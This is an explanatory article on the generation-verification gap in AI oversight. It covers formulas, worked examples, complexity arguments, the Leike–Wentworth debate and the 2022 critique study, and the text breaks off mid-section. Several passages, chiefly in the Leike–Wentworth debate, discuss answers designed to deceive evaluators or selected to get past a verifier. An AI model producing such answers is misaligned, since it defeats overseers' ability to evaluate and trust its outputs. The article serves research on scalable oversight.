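# How the gap between producing and checking answers differs across summaries, code and mathematics

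## What the gap measures and what makes an answer checkable

The generation–verification gap is the gain in average answer quality from using a verifier to filter or rank a language model's answers, rather than picking one at random. A verifier is a program, person or language model that accepts, rejects or ranks answers. Researchers call it self-verification when a model grades its own answers. A gap above zero means that the verifier can tell good answers from bad ones, at least a little, on questions that the model answers well only some of the time.

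Much of the interest in the gap comes from work on scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor in that position cannot demonstrate the right answer but may still be able to recognise it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme that relies on this possibility. People give feedback on what a system does, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, then makes the system more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. With language models, the feedback usually consists of human preferences between answers.

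Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train systems to do things people could not do themselves, then use those systems to help evaluate the next, more capable one. If it fails at some step, the feedback at that step is no better than the supervisor's own attempt at the task.

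At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques, or written statements of flaws in an answer, as a way to help human evaluators. Their motivating example is a bug in a program, which takes less work to confirm once someone points it out than to find. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the idea with the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than writing one.

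The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one has recognized limits. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since deciding whether "yes" is right amounts to answering the question. They expect the advantage to return when the user also wants an explanation. Saunders and colleagues worry that checking can become circular. For example, a plan for solving climate change raises hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Finding out whether checking is easier therefore requires a numerical measurement for each task.

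### The gap and the relative gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, supplied the formulas. Take a generator (the model that writes the answers), a verifier and a set of prompts. Every answer has a true quality, up to some maximum U; in mathematics this is usually 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Let a(x) be the average true quality of the generator's answers to prompt x, and b(x) the average after the verifier has filtered them. Then:

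gap = average over all prompts of [ b(x) − a(x) ]

relative gap = average over all prompts of [ (b(x) − a(x)) / (U − a(x)) ]

The relative gap is calculated by dividing the gap for each prompt by the room left for improvement on that prompt. The filter can be a threshold that keeps every answer scoring above it, or any other rule that gives more weight to higher-scoring answers.

Song and colleagues illustrate the gap with a school word problem about how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. A model answers five times. Three answers are $10, which is correct, one is $6, and one is $8 because it adds a $2 bonus that isn't in the question. Accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The verifier accepts two of the $10 answers and, wrongly, the one with the bonus. It rejects the $6 answer and wrongly rejects the third $10 answer, which used a rate of 20 cents a minute. Two of the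 three accepted answers are right, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. Accuracy could have risen by at most 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or 16.7%.

This verifier is wrong about two answers in five and still produces a positive gap. Accepting every answer would give the same error rate here but a gap of zero, because the gap depends on whether the verifier tends to accept better answers. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between the verifier's decisions (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the true quality of the answers, divided by the share of answers accepted. In the babysitting case that is 0.04/0.6, which again gives 0.067. If a generator's answers are all equally good, the gap is zero even for a perfect verifier. This makes domains harder to compare, because a small gap may reflect either a weak verifier or answers that hardly differ in quality.

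The plain gap penalises good generators, so the relative gap divides it by the generator's error rate. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. But the division gives more weight to prompts where the model is already accurate. Suppose we add a second prompt to the babysitting question, and filtering lifts accuracy on it from 90% to 95%. Its gap is only 5 points, but its relative gap is 50%. Across the two prompts, the gap averages 5.8 points and the relative gap 33.3%, and most of the relative gap comes from the second prompt, which has the smaller gain. When nearly all answers are already right, the error rate is so small that one misjudged answer can swing the result.

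Many experiments use best-of-N instead of a threshold. They sample N answers and keep the one that the verifier ranks highest. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 84% with two samples and to 99% with five. Two studies that use different N can therefore report very different gaps for equally good verifiers.

Papers also use these terms inconsistently. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. On the babysitting question this is the same 6.7 points. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use "generation-verification gap" to mean nearly the opposite. Their gap is the share of prompts for which at least one of K answers is right, minus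 the share for which the verifier selects a right one. On the babysitting question, with K at five and a random pick among the accepted answers, that gives 100% minus 66.7%, or 33.3 points. This is the loss that remains after verification, so a better verifier makes it smaller, while making the gap of Song and colleagues larger.

### What can serve as a verifier

When a program can decide whether an answer is correct, it is usually the preferred verifier. This automatic check may be a test suite that runs a piece of code, a routine that compares a final answer with the right one, or a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of a formal logic. An answer key is the set of reference answers an experimenter uses to score results. A task is checkable if an automatic check or an answer key exists for it.

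Open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary or a story, have neither, so a person or a model judges the quality of the output. Judges often use a rubric, a list of criteria for the answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses rubrics to train models on short fiction and health questions. Reward models and model judges are appealing because they can score almost any output, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues class them as weak verifiers, with noisy, poorly calibrated scores and a tendency to accept wrong answers.

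Training methods differ in the same way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward, without a person or reward model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this reward is less noisy than human preference, but right answers may be rare, and the check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Even a fully automatic score can miss the purpose of a task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of search questions, where the standard overlap score also rewards imprecise extracts.

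### Three meanings of "verifiable"

The word "verifiable" covers at least three different properties, and a task can have one of them without the others.

Sometimes "checkable" means that the experimenter has an answer key. Competition mathematics is the usual example. Anyone with the key can mark a final answer at a glance, but only because someone has already solved the problem. Without the key, according to the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability*, checking an answer becomes almost as hard as finding it, because the useful evidence is in the derivation, not in the final number.

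An answer is sometimes checkable because the verifier can run an automatic check, which doesn't require an answer key. In an example from *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the factors. Finding them is practically impossible, but multiplying a proposed pair takes a split second, and the person checking doesn't need to have seen the original primes. An automatic check doesn't always save work, though. A program that confirms the sum of two 900-digit numbers does about as much work as adding them, and the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists this sum among the tasks that are equally hard to do and to check.

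Sometimes the gap means that checking takes less work or knowledge than producing. The same essay gives the example of a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which a layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson has no reference website to compare it with and runs no test suite. Checking can also take more work than producing. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet proposed in one sentence may need years of study to show whether it is healthy.

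Oversight plans depend on checking being easier than producing, as in the website example. Experimenters need an answer key or an automatic check, since otherwise they cannot tell whether the verifier was right. Some tasks meet only one of these requirements. An easy check in principle also does not guarantee a gap in practice. On small Sudoku puzzles, which a few lines of code can check, Song and colleagues found a sizeable gap only for the largest models they tried.

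The table places seven kinds of task on the three scales. Its last column is a rough judgement that depends on the tools the verifier has.

| Task | Answer key for scoring? | Automatic check for the verifier? | Checking easier than producing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested code | Yes, if the experimenter holds tests back | Yes, if tests come with the task, though they cover only part of correctness | Yes with good tests; often not by reading alone |
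| Formal proof | Unnecessary, since the proof checker scores | Yes, for the statement as formalised | Yes |
| Final-answer mathematics | Yes | No | Hardly, for a bare answer; more so with the derivation |
| Informal proof | Partly: expert grades or reference proofs | No | Contested |
| Trivia | Yes | No, short of looking the answer up | Unclear from memory; usually yes with a search engine |
| Summary | No | No | Plausible, for someone who has read the source |
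| Short fiction | No | No | Often assumed, hard to establish |

Formal proof is the clearest case because, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), the world that matters in mathematics is the formal system itself. Software has to work in the real world, which its tests only model, and do what people want, which the written requirements may not capture.

The gap is harder to judge for informal proofs, which mathematicians write in ordinary prose. On 31 problems for which models both wrote and graded proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports only a weak link between how well a model wrote proofs and its overall score as a grader, but a strong link between how well it wrote proofs and how well it rejected invalid ones. Catching a mistake in a proof may well require much of the knowledge needed to write it. If so, the supervisor has less of an advantage than the general claim that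 checking is easier than producing suggests.

The entry for trivia is uncertain because the evidence conflicts. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it.

An answer key may also be of little use to a program. Many questions outside mathematics and code have a good reference answer, but an equally good reply may share few words with it, so an exact comparison fails. *RLPR* (2025) works around this in training by using the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference answer as the reward. Davidson and colleagues used another language model to compare replies with the correct answers. This requires a judge again, but its task is much smaller than deciding from scratch whether an answer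 is true.

### Scoring with a hidden answer key

In most measurements on checkable tasks, the experimenter has an answer key that the verifier does not see. The generator answers each problem many times. The verifier sees the problem and a proposed answer, and returns a verdict or a score. The experimenter filters the answers by that score, then uses the key to compare accuracy before and after filtering. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt and had the model score each of its own answers once. They filtered by those scores and used the key only to calculate the two accuracy figures, whose difference is the gap.

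Lu and colleagues ran the design with 37 models on nine benchmarks, and let models grade the work of other models as well as their own. The verifiers reasoned in writing before they returned "correct" or "incorrect". For most benchmarks, the researchers scored answers by exact comparison with a single right answer. Sudoku puzzles and 3-SAT problems (which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) can have several valid solutions, so the researchers scored those with an automatic check of the task's rules instead of an answer key. The verifiers had no program to check the rules and still had to reach their verdicts by reasoning.

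The human version of this design is called sandwiching. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a layperson evaluating a model's answer, with an expert's knowledge used only afterwards to establish whether the layperson judged correctly. In both versions the verifier isn't given the answer, as in real oversight, but someone outside the experiment can still tell how well the verifier did.

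Answer keys have three limitations. They exist only for questions that somebody has already answered, while the worry about systems stronger than people concerns unsolved questions. A key that lists only final answers gives full credit to a correct number reached by bad reasoning. If a key was on the web when a model was trained, the model may have seen it, and a verifier that remembers the answers will look better at checking than it is.

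The formula for the gap contains the true quality of each answer, but summaries and fiction have no answer key to supply it, so the design needs a substitute. Saunders and colleagues use human labellers' judgments of summaries and name the lack of ground truth as a limitation. Motwani and colleagues define the gap almost exactly as Song and colleagues do, with best-of-N as the filter, but they measure quality with scores from GPT-5.2, a stronger model from outside the experiment. The covariance that drives the gap is then between the verifier's scores and GPT-5.2's scores. If both models score longer stories higher, best-of-N will select longer stories, GPT-5.2 will rate them above the average draw, and the gap will be positive even if no reader enjoys them more. A shared preference cannot inflate scores in this way when answers are checked against a key of right and wrong answers that was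 fixed in advance.

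## Theoretical reasons for the gap to differ between tasks

Several theoretical arguments suggest the gap should be large on some tasks and small on others. The oldest comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Problems with short certificates

A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It belongs to NP if every instance with a solution has a short certificate, usually the solution itself, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take far longer. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

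The 3-SAT problem illustrates the gap between producing and checking answers. A 3-SAT formula might have 50 true-or-false variables and 200 clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. A program can check a proposed assignment by reading through the clauses and making at most 600 comparisons. An exhaustive search for an assignment covers 2^50 possibilities, or about a million billion. Better algorithms exist, but all known algorithms still take exponential time on the hardest formulas.

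Sudoku is similar. A completed 9×9 grid needs 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, while a solver may have to try and abandon many partial grids. The theory covers only Sudoku generalised to grids of any size, because it describes how the work grows as the grid gets larger.

The argument is about worst cases. If P and NP differ, every algorithm is slow on some 3-SAT formulas, but a test set may not contain them. A formula with few clauses often has so many solutions that a simple search finds one almost at once.

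It also assumes an exact check, which a program can provide but a language model might not, even when the check takes little compute. If a model reads 200 clauses and judges each one correctly 99% of the time, independently, it checks the whole formula without a mistake only 13% of the time.

Many questions have no short certificate. An assignment that satisfies a formula proves that the formula has a solution, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every formula that has none. Claims that something is absent often lack a short certificate too. One failing input shows that a program has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every possible input.

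Trivia falls outside the argument for another reason. Checking an answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it. If someone asks who painted a portrait, nothing in the name they get back helps to confirm it. A reference book would supply a certificate, but the person answering could have used the book too.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) classifies tasks by how much the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Formal proofs and arithmetic are "fully verifiable" because the question alone determines the answer. Factual questions are "ideally verifiable" because extra context, such as a retrieved document, can settle them. Creative writing is "unverifiable" because the right output depends on tastes that have no fixed value. The classification does not account for how hard the output is to find, so it puts addition and theorem proving in the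 same class, although only a proof is much easier to check than to find.

Even on trivia, self-verification can produce a small gap without any extra knowledge. Suppose a model gives one name a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, these chances are accurate, and it samples answers in the same proportions. A sampled answer is then right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a verifier that always picks the more likely name is right 60% of the time.

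### Freivalds's check for matrix products

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check matrix multiplication using random numbers. It takes much less computation than the obvious check, which is to multiply the matrices again and compare the results.

To check whether C is the product of two n×n matrices A and B, a checker can choose a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 at random, compute A(Br) and Cr, and reject C if they differ. A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two values of its j-th entry makes that row times r equal zero. At least half of all the vectors therefore reveal the error, so a wrong product passes k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2^k.

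For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check detects the mistake. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. The check detects the mistake for two of the four possible choices of r.

The claim that matrix products offer no shortcut for checking is false in general, and the savings are large for big matrices. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of Freivalds's check takes about three million. A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds.

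It is closer to true for the small matrices that a language model might multiply in writing. A round of checking takes about 3n² multiplications and the full product takes n³, so ten rounds save work only when n is above 30. The model must also have learned the method and use it, because multiplying again saves no work.

Checking a matrix product can take fewer steps than computing it, because multiplying matrices takes many more steps than reading them. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers saves little work, because adding them takes hardly more work than reading them, and a reliable check has to read them too.

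### Whether a verifier is easier to learn

Complexity theory counts steps of computation. Language models learn from examples, so the gap also depends on how many examples it takes to learn to judge answers compared with learning to produce them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. A developer who has pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, can train the model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model on the pairs and then use it for reinforcement learning. This two-stage method usually works better, even though the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lacked.

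Their first theorem gives conditions under which the detour achieves nothing. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that a model gives answer y, and r(y) for the score that a reward model gives it. Both methods assume that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Now suppose that the two classes match, so that every available reward function equals log π for some available model, and every available model supplies one. The proof then takes three steps:

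1. Fitting the reward model picks the r̂ that makes the recorded preferences most likely. Because the classes match, r̂ = log π̂ for some model π̂, and direct training would pick this same π̂.
2. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for varied answers, produces the model that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)).
3. Since exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y), reinforcement learning returns π̂.

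The theorem assumes perfect optimization and leaves out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A second theorem includes that penalty but also assumes that the available models include the best possible ones. When the classes match, using a separate verifier has no advantage over direct training, however much preference data there is.

Yet the two-stage method did better when Swamy and colleagues built both versions from the same starting model and data for a summarization task. They suggest the verifier may have a simpler function to learn. In their maze example, a verifier needs to know only that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a model that produces routes has to learn which way to turn at every cell.

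In a standard bound from classical learning theory, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so a simpler, smaller class of verifiers would need fewer examples. But Swamy and colleagues point out that such bounds often predict the behaviour of neural networks badly, and that matching classes of generators and verifiers contain equally many candidates.

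The argument therefore relies on a different property: neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the class of functions is large. If a simple reward function explains the preferences, training the reward model finds it. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the models that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training has to search all models.

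This explanation is still a hypothesis. Swamy and colleagues prefer it because they found less evidence against it than against five rivals. Nobody has a general way to measure the simplicity of a function that judges whether a summary is good. The explanation also concerns how much data is needed to learn, not the size of the gap in a trained model.

The argument gives little reason to expect an advantage for trivia, since a function that marks factual answers right or wrong has to contain the facts. However, Davidson and colleagues found that models recognise a new fact before they can recall it, which suggests that recognition may need less training.

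### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a claim about training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
- Solutions to the same problem are easy to rank by how good they are.

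According to Wei's "verifier's law", how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. This problem has all five properties that Wei says make a task verifiable, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks, can optimize solutions to problems of this kind.

In support of the law, he observes that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker because, as he also notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. If researchers mostly build benchmarks they can mark, there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

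The law concerns how easy a task is to train on and doesn't predict the size of the gap. Long addition, for example, is easy to train on because a program can mark sums quickly and without noise, yet checking a sum takes almost as much work as doing it.

Wei describes answer keys and test suites as work done in advance to make checking easier. Sometimes such work helps only in part. A list of famous Dutch footballers confirms many answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a name missing from the list may still be right. The work also helps only those who have access to it. If the trainer has the answer key for a competition mathematics problem but the verifier does not, the key doesn't make the verifier's task easier.

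A model judge can score stories quickly, in parallel and on a continuous scale. But people disagree about which stories are good, and scores don't track quality closely. By Wei's criteria, stories should therefore be harder to train on than mathematics, though this leaves open whether a good story is easier to recognise than to write.

### Novelty, search and approximate judges

Motwani and colleagues argue informally that the advantage of evaluating over generating should be larger in creative work than elsewhere. Anyone with a verifier can generate answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap depends on how long the search takes. A story has to be both good and unlike existing stories, which steers the writer away from familiar solutions and lengthens the search, while a judge only has to assess the finished work.

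A Sudoku checker accepts only correct grids, so it will eventually find one if it tests enough candidates. A story verifier judges quality only approximately. Using it to choose among drafts can raise the expected quality but can't guarantee a good result, because with enough drafts it may choose one that merely appeals to its biases.

Motwani and colleagues derive a formula that helps to weigh the two points. When a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt,

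gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between the two answers. The judge's skill, ν, is its chance of picking the better answer minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality.

A model that answers a mathematics problem correctly 60% of the time gives one right and one wrong answer in 48% of pairs, so μ is 0.48. A perfect verifier has a skill of 0.5, so the gap is 0.48 × 0.5, or 0.24. Suppose instead that pairs of stories differ by 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time. The judge's skill is 0.1, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. A perfect judge would raise it to 0.1.

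The argument from novelty doesn't show that either factor is large. If the search is hard, good stories will be rare among a model's drafts. Suppose one draft in 100 is excellent and the others are equally dull. Even a perfect judge choosing between two drafts would then find an excellent one only about 2% of the time, and it would need many more drafts for its skill to make much difference. Novelty may also make judging harder, because the judge has to know what other writers have already done.

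### Leike and Wentworth on the general rule

In 2022 two alignment researchers disagreed about whether evaluation is generally easier than generation. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI and had been the lead author of the 2018 research programme on reward modelling, defended the claim that it is in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

Besides NP problems, Leike cites games, where spectators can see who is ahead without being able to play as well, and smartphones, which buyers can compare but could not build. He adds that employers would promote and dismiss people almost at random if judging work were no easier than doing it. He also reports that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

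That figure is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees' standard is a good one, only that they share it.

Leike accepts that the rule that checking is easier than producing has exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that an encrypted picture shows a dog. When Leike repeated the signature example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but producing it requires a secret key.

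He also raises two problems for oversight. Answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. And if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, they may find it easier to rewrite it than to discover a hidden flaw.

John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, checking is easier than generating among those problems, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

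Commenters replied that Wentworth's example changes the task. In an NP problem, the solver and the verifier are given the same instance, whereas in the example the generator picks an easy instance and the verifier has to handle any instance. For a fixed problem, checking can't be harder than solving, because the verifier can ignore the proposed certificate and solve the problem itself.

One commenter compared the example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a 12-inch pile, but very hard to check that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough. Someone who had delegated the job could, however, ask for a taller pile, just as a supervisor can insist on a program that obviously halts.

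Wentworth answered that this may not work against an adversary who searches for cases that fool the supervisor. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that secure software is easier to write than to verify. The commenter responded that a correct report of a security flaw is usually easy to confirm, and that AI systems could help supply such reports. Another commenter asked how that would show that no flaws remain.

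Leike and Wentworth had discussed the question earlier in 2022, in the comments on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth argued there that selecting research proposals because they look promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought unaided people were unlikely to reject every bad proposal. He was optimistic because of a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

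Much of the disagreement is about which answers the verifier has to check. The gap can be large for a generator's ordinary answers but disappear, or become negative, for answers selected because they pass the check. Leike's everyday examples support a positive gap for ordinary answers, while Wentworth's objection applies most strongly to answers produced to get past the verifier.

### Predictions for each domain

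The theoretical case for a gap is clearest for formal proofs and large constraint puzzles such as Sudoku and 3-SAT, where a verifier that can apply the rules without error should have a considerable advantage over a generator that has to search. In competition mathematics, a final number alone doesn't show that it is correct, so there is little theoretical reason to expect an advantage from checking it. A written derivation gives the verifier steps to check, but no theorem establishes how reliably a model will spot a gap in informal reasoning.

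For code, the predicted gap depends on whether the checker has to show that a program is wrong or that it is correct. A failing input is a short proof that a program is wrong, so confirming a reported bug should be easier than finding it. In general, there is no comparably short proof that a program is correct on every input.

The same distinction applies within summaries. A verifier can check for invented content by looking in the source for support for each statement. To check that nothing important is missing, the verifier has to consider the whole source and decide what matters. The complexity argument therefore suggests that inventions are easier to check for than omissions. It doesn't apply to judging which of two summaries is better overall.

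The argument from novelty predicts that judges of fiction will have an advantage, but not that their judgements will be accurate. Health advice combines factual claims, which resemble trivia, with outcomes that a reader may be unable to observe. In Leike's example of nutritional supplements, most buyers can't tell whether a product works or even contains what its label lists, and the market is often full of poor products.

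None of these arguments gives a number that could be used to compare domains. A model that can barely follow the rules of Sudoku may show no gap on it, but may have a rough sense of good prose and show a gap on stories. The theory is compatible with both results.

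## The 2022 comparison of summaries with synthetic tasks

A model that can tell when an answer is poor but can't point out the flaw is of limited use to a supervisor. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues measured both abilities on summaries, which people judged, and on four kinds of problem that a program could score exactly. Theirs appears to be the first study to put tasks judged by people and tasks scored exactly on the same scale.

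### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to verify an answer. In discrimination, the model reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer contains a flaw, without giving a reason. In critique, the model describes one flaw, and a person or a program checks whether the flaw is real.

One example in the 2022 comparison is a summary of a story's setting. The story is about a king who does all the work himself, and the ending reveals that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. A discriminator would indicate only that the summary is probably flawed, while the critique identifies the setting as a video game.

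They compare three quantities:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discrimination, is the average quality when the model samples two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- C, for critique, is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each of the two answers. A person or program checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid critique wins.

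D − G is the generation–verification gap for self-verification with best-of-2. C − G is the same kind of gap, but the verifier is a model that writes critiques combined with someone or something that checks them. D − C is the discrimination–critique gap, and a positive value suggests that the model detects some flaws it fails to describe.

Saunders and colleagues expected a model's ability to tell good answers from bad (D) to be at least as high as its ability to critique them (C) on most tasks, since people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. They were less sure whether C would exceed the ability to produce good answers (G). Criticising a weak plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone may know how to smile for a photograph and still struggle to say why another smile looks false. If C were below G, training on critiques could fail to discourage bad answers,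 because the model could not always explain what was wrong with them even when it could write better ones.

The researchers compared tasks by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. Generation has a win rate of 50% by definition. With best-of-2, the ordinary answer is one of the two candidates. A perfect verifier selects it half the time, which is a tie, and selects a better one the other half, which is a win, so its win rate is 75%.

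That ceiling assumes one answer is always better than the other. When answers are either right or wrong, many pairs tie, and the win rate is (1 + gain in accuracy)/2. With two samples, a perfect verifier that raises accuracy from 60% to 84% has a win rate of only 62%, and the highest possible win rate at any accuracy is 62.5%. The common scale is therefore suitable for comparing whether results are positive or negative, but a higher win rate on summaries than on addition doesn't mean that the verifier is better at judging summaries.

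### The tasks and the models

Each summary was at most a paragraph long and covered one aspect of a passage, such as what it said about a particular person. OpenAI's labelers, paid contractors, wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics that needed more than a keyword search.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five GPT-3-style models to imitate labelers. The training data for summaries included about 6,200 summaries, 31,000 judgments of whether an answer contained a flaw, and 15,000 critiques. Each model learned all the tasks together, so the critic should have the same knowledge as the model that wrote the answers. The models had different pre-training data, so the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted held-out examples rather than by parameter count.

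The four synthetic tasks were adding two six-digit numbers, solving 3-SAT formulas, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage from RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams. The researchers chose tasks that most of the models could do with some difficulty, and where a critique is easier to check than an answer. For example, if a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and a program can check that one digit.

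### Results

Discrimination and critique both beat generation on every task, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, both advantages may have grown slightly with model size.

Checking a sum takes almost as much work as computing it, so the advantage on addition may come from how the researchers sampled answers to the synthetic tasks. They sampled answers in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them. As with trivia, a verifier can then gain just by rejecting answers to which the model gave a low probability.

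The comparison between discrimination and critique came out differently from task to task:

| Task | What a valid critique contains | Who or what scores the answers | Better verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any real flaw, such as missing or wrong information | Labelers | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT | A clause that the proposed values don't satisfy | A program | Discrimination |
| Addition | A wrong digit and its correct value | A program | Critique |
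| Alphabetizing | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | A program | Critique |
| RACE questions | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | A program with an answer key | Critique |

Whether a task is judged or scored exactly does not explain the sign of the gap between discrimination and critique. 3-SAT is scored exactly, but its gap has the same sign as the gap for summaries and the opposite sign from the other synthetic tasks. The form of the critique does not explain the sign either. In both 3-SAT and alphabetizing, the critic only has to find a broken rule, yet discrimination did better on one and critique on the other.

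On summaries, the discrimination–critique gap stayed roughly constant across the five models. Saunders and colleagues report that it may have decreased with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but that it increased on RACE. The gap on RACE was negative, so the increase could mean that discrimination was catching up with critique, which was already close to the best possible performance. They describe the synthetic trends as inconsistent and conclude that the gap depends on the task.

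### The advantage of checked critiques

Critique may do better on some synthetic tasks partly because of how the researchers measured it. The discriminator has to judge answers without help, while a program checks the model's critiques and discards the invalid ones. The model can therefore submit a critique even when it has little confidence in it. Saunders and colleagues call this a small search against the truth.

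When a pair has one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has no valid critique, so the program will never reject it. If the model names a real error in the wrong answer 60% of the time, it selects the right answer in those cases and guesses in the rest, which makes it correct on 80% of such pairs. The discriminator has to be correct on more than 80% to produce a positive gap. A critic that never finds an error still scores 50% by guessing, whereas a bad discriminator can do worse than chance.

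The researchers suspected that this explained the negative gaps. They expected discrimination to outperform critiquing on those tasks if a model, instead of the program, judged the critiques, but they didn't test that prediction. They also expected the advantage to shrink in larger models, because learning to recognise a valid critique is fairly easy. They still regarded the advantage as a real benefit of having a human check the critiques.

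On summaries, showing a labeler eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing one, as did using the model to pick the best of eight critiques. Both methods still appeared to fall short of discrimination, so the positive gap on summaries doesn't seem to come only from allowing the critic a single attempt.

When critiques were used to choose the best summary, choosing from four consistently gave better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have given worse results than choosing from four. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a critic that helps choose between two ordinary answers may be less reliable when choosing from a much larger set.

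### How much the labelers missed

The results for summaries depend on the labelers' scores, and another experiment in the same study shows how much labelers can overlook.

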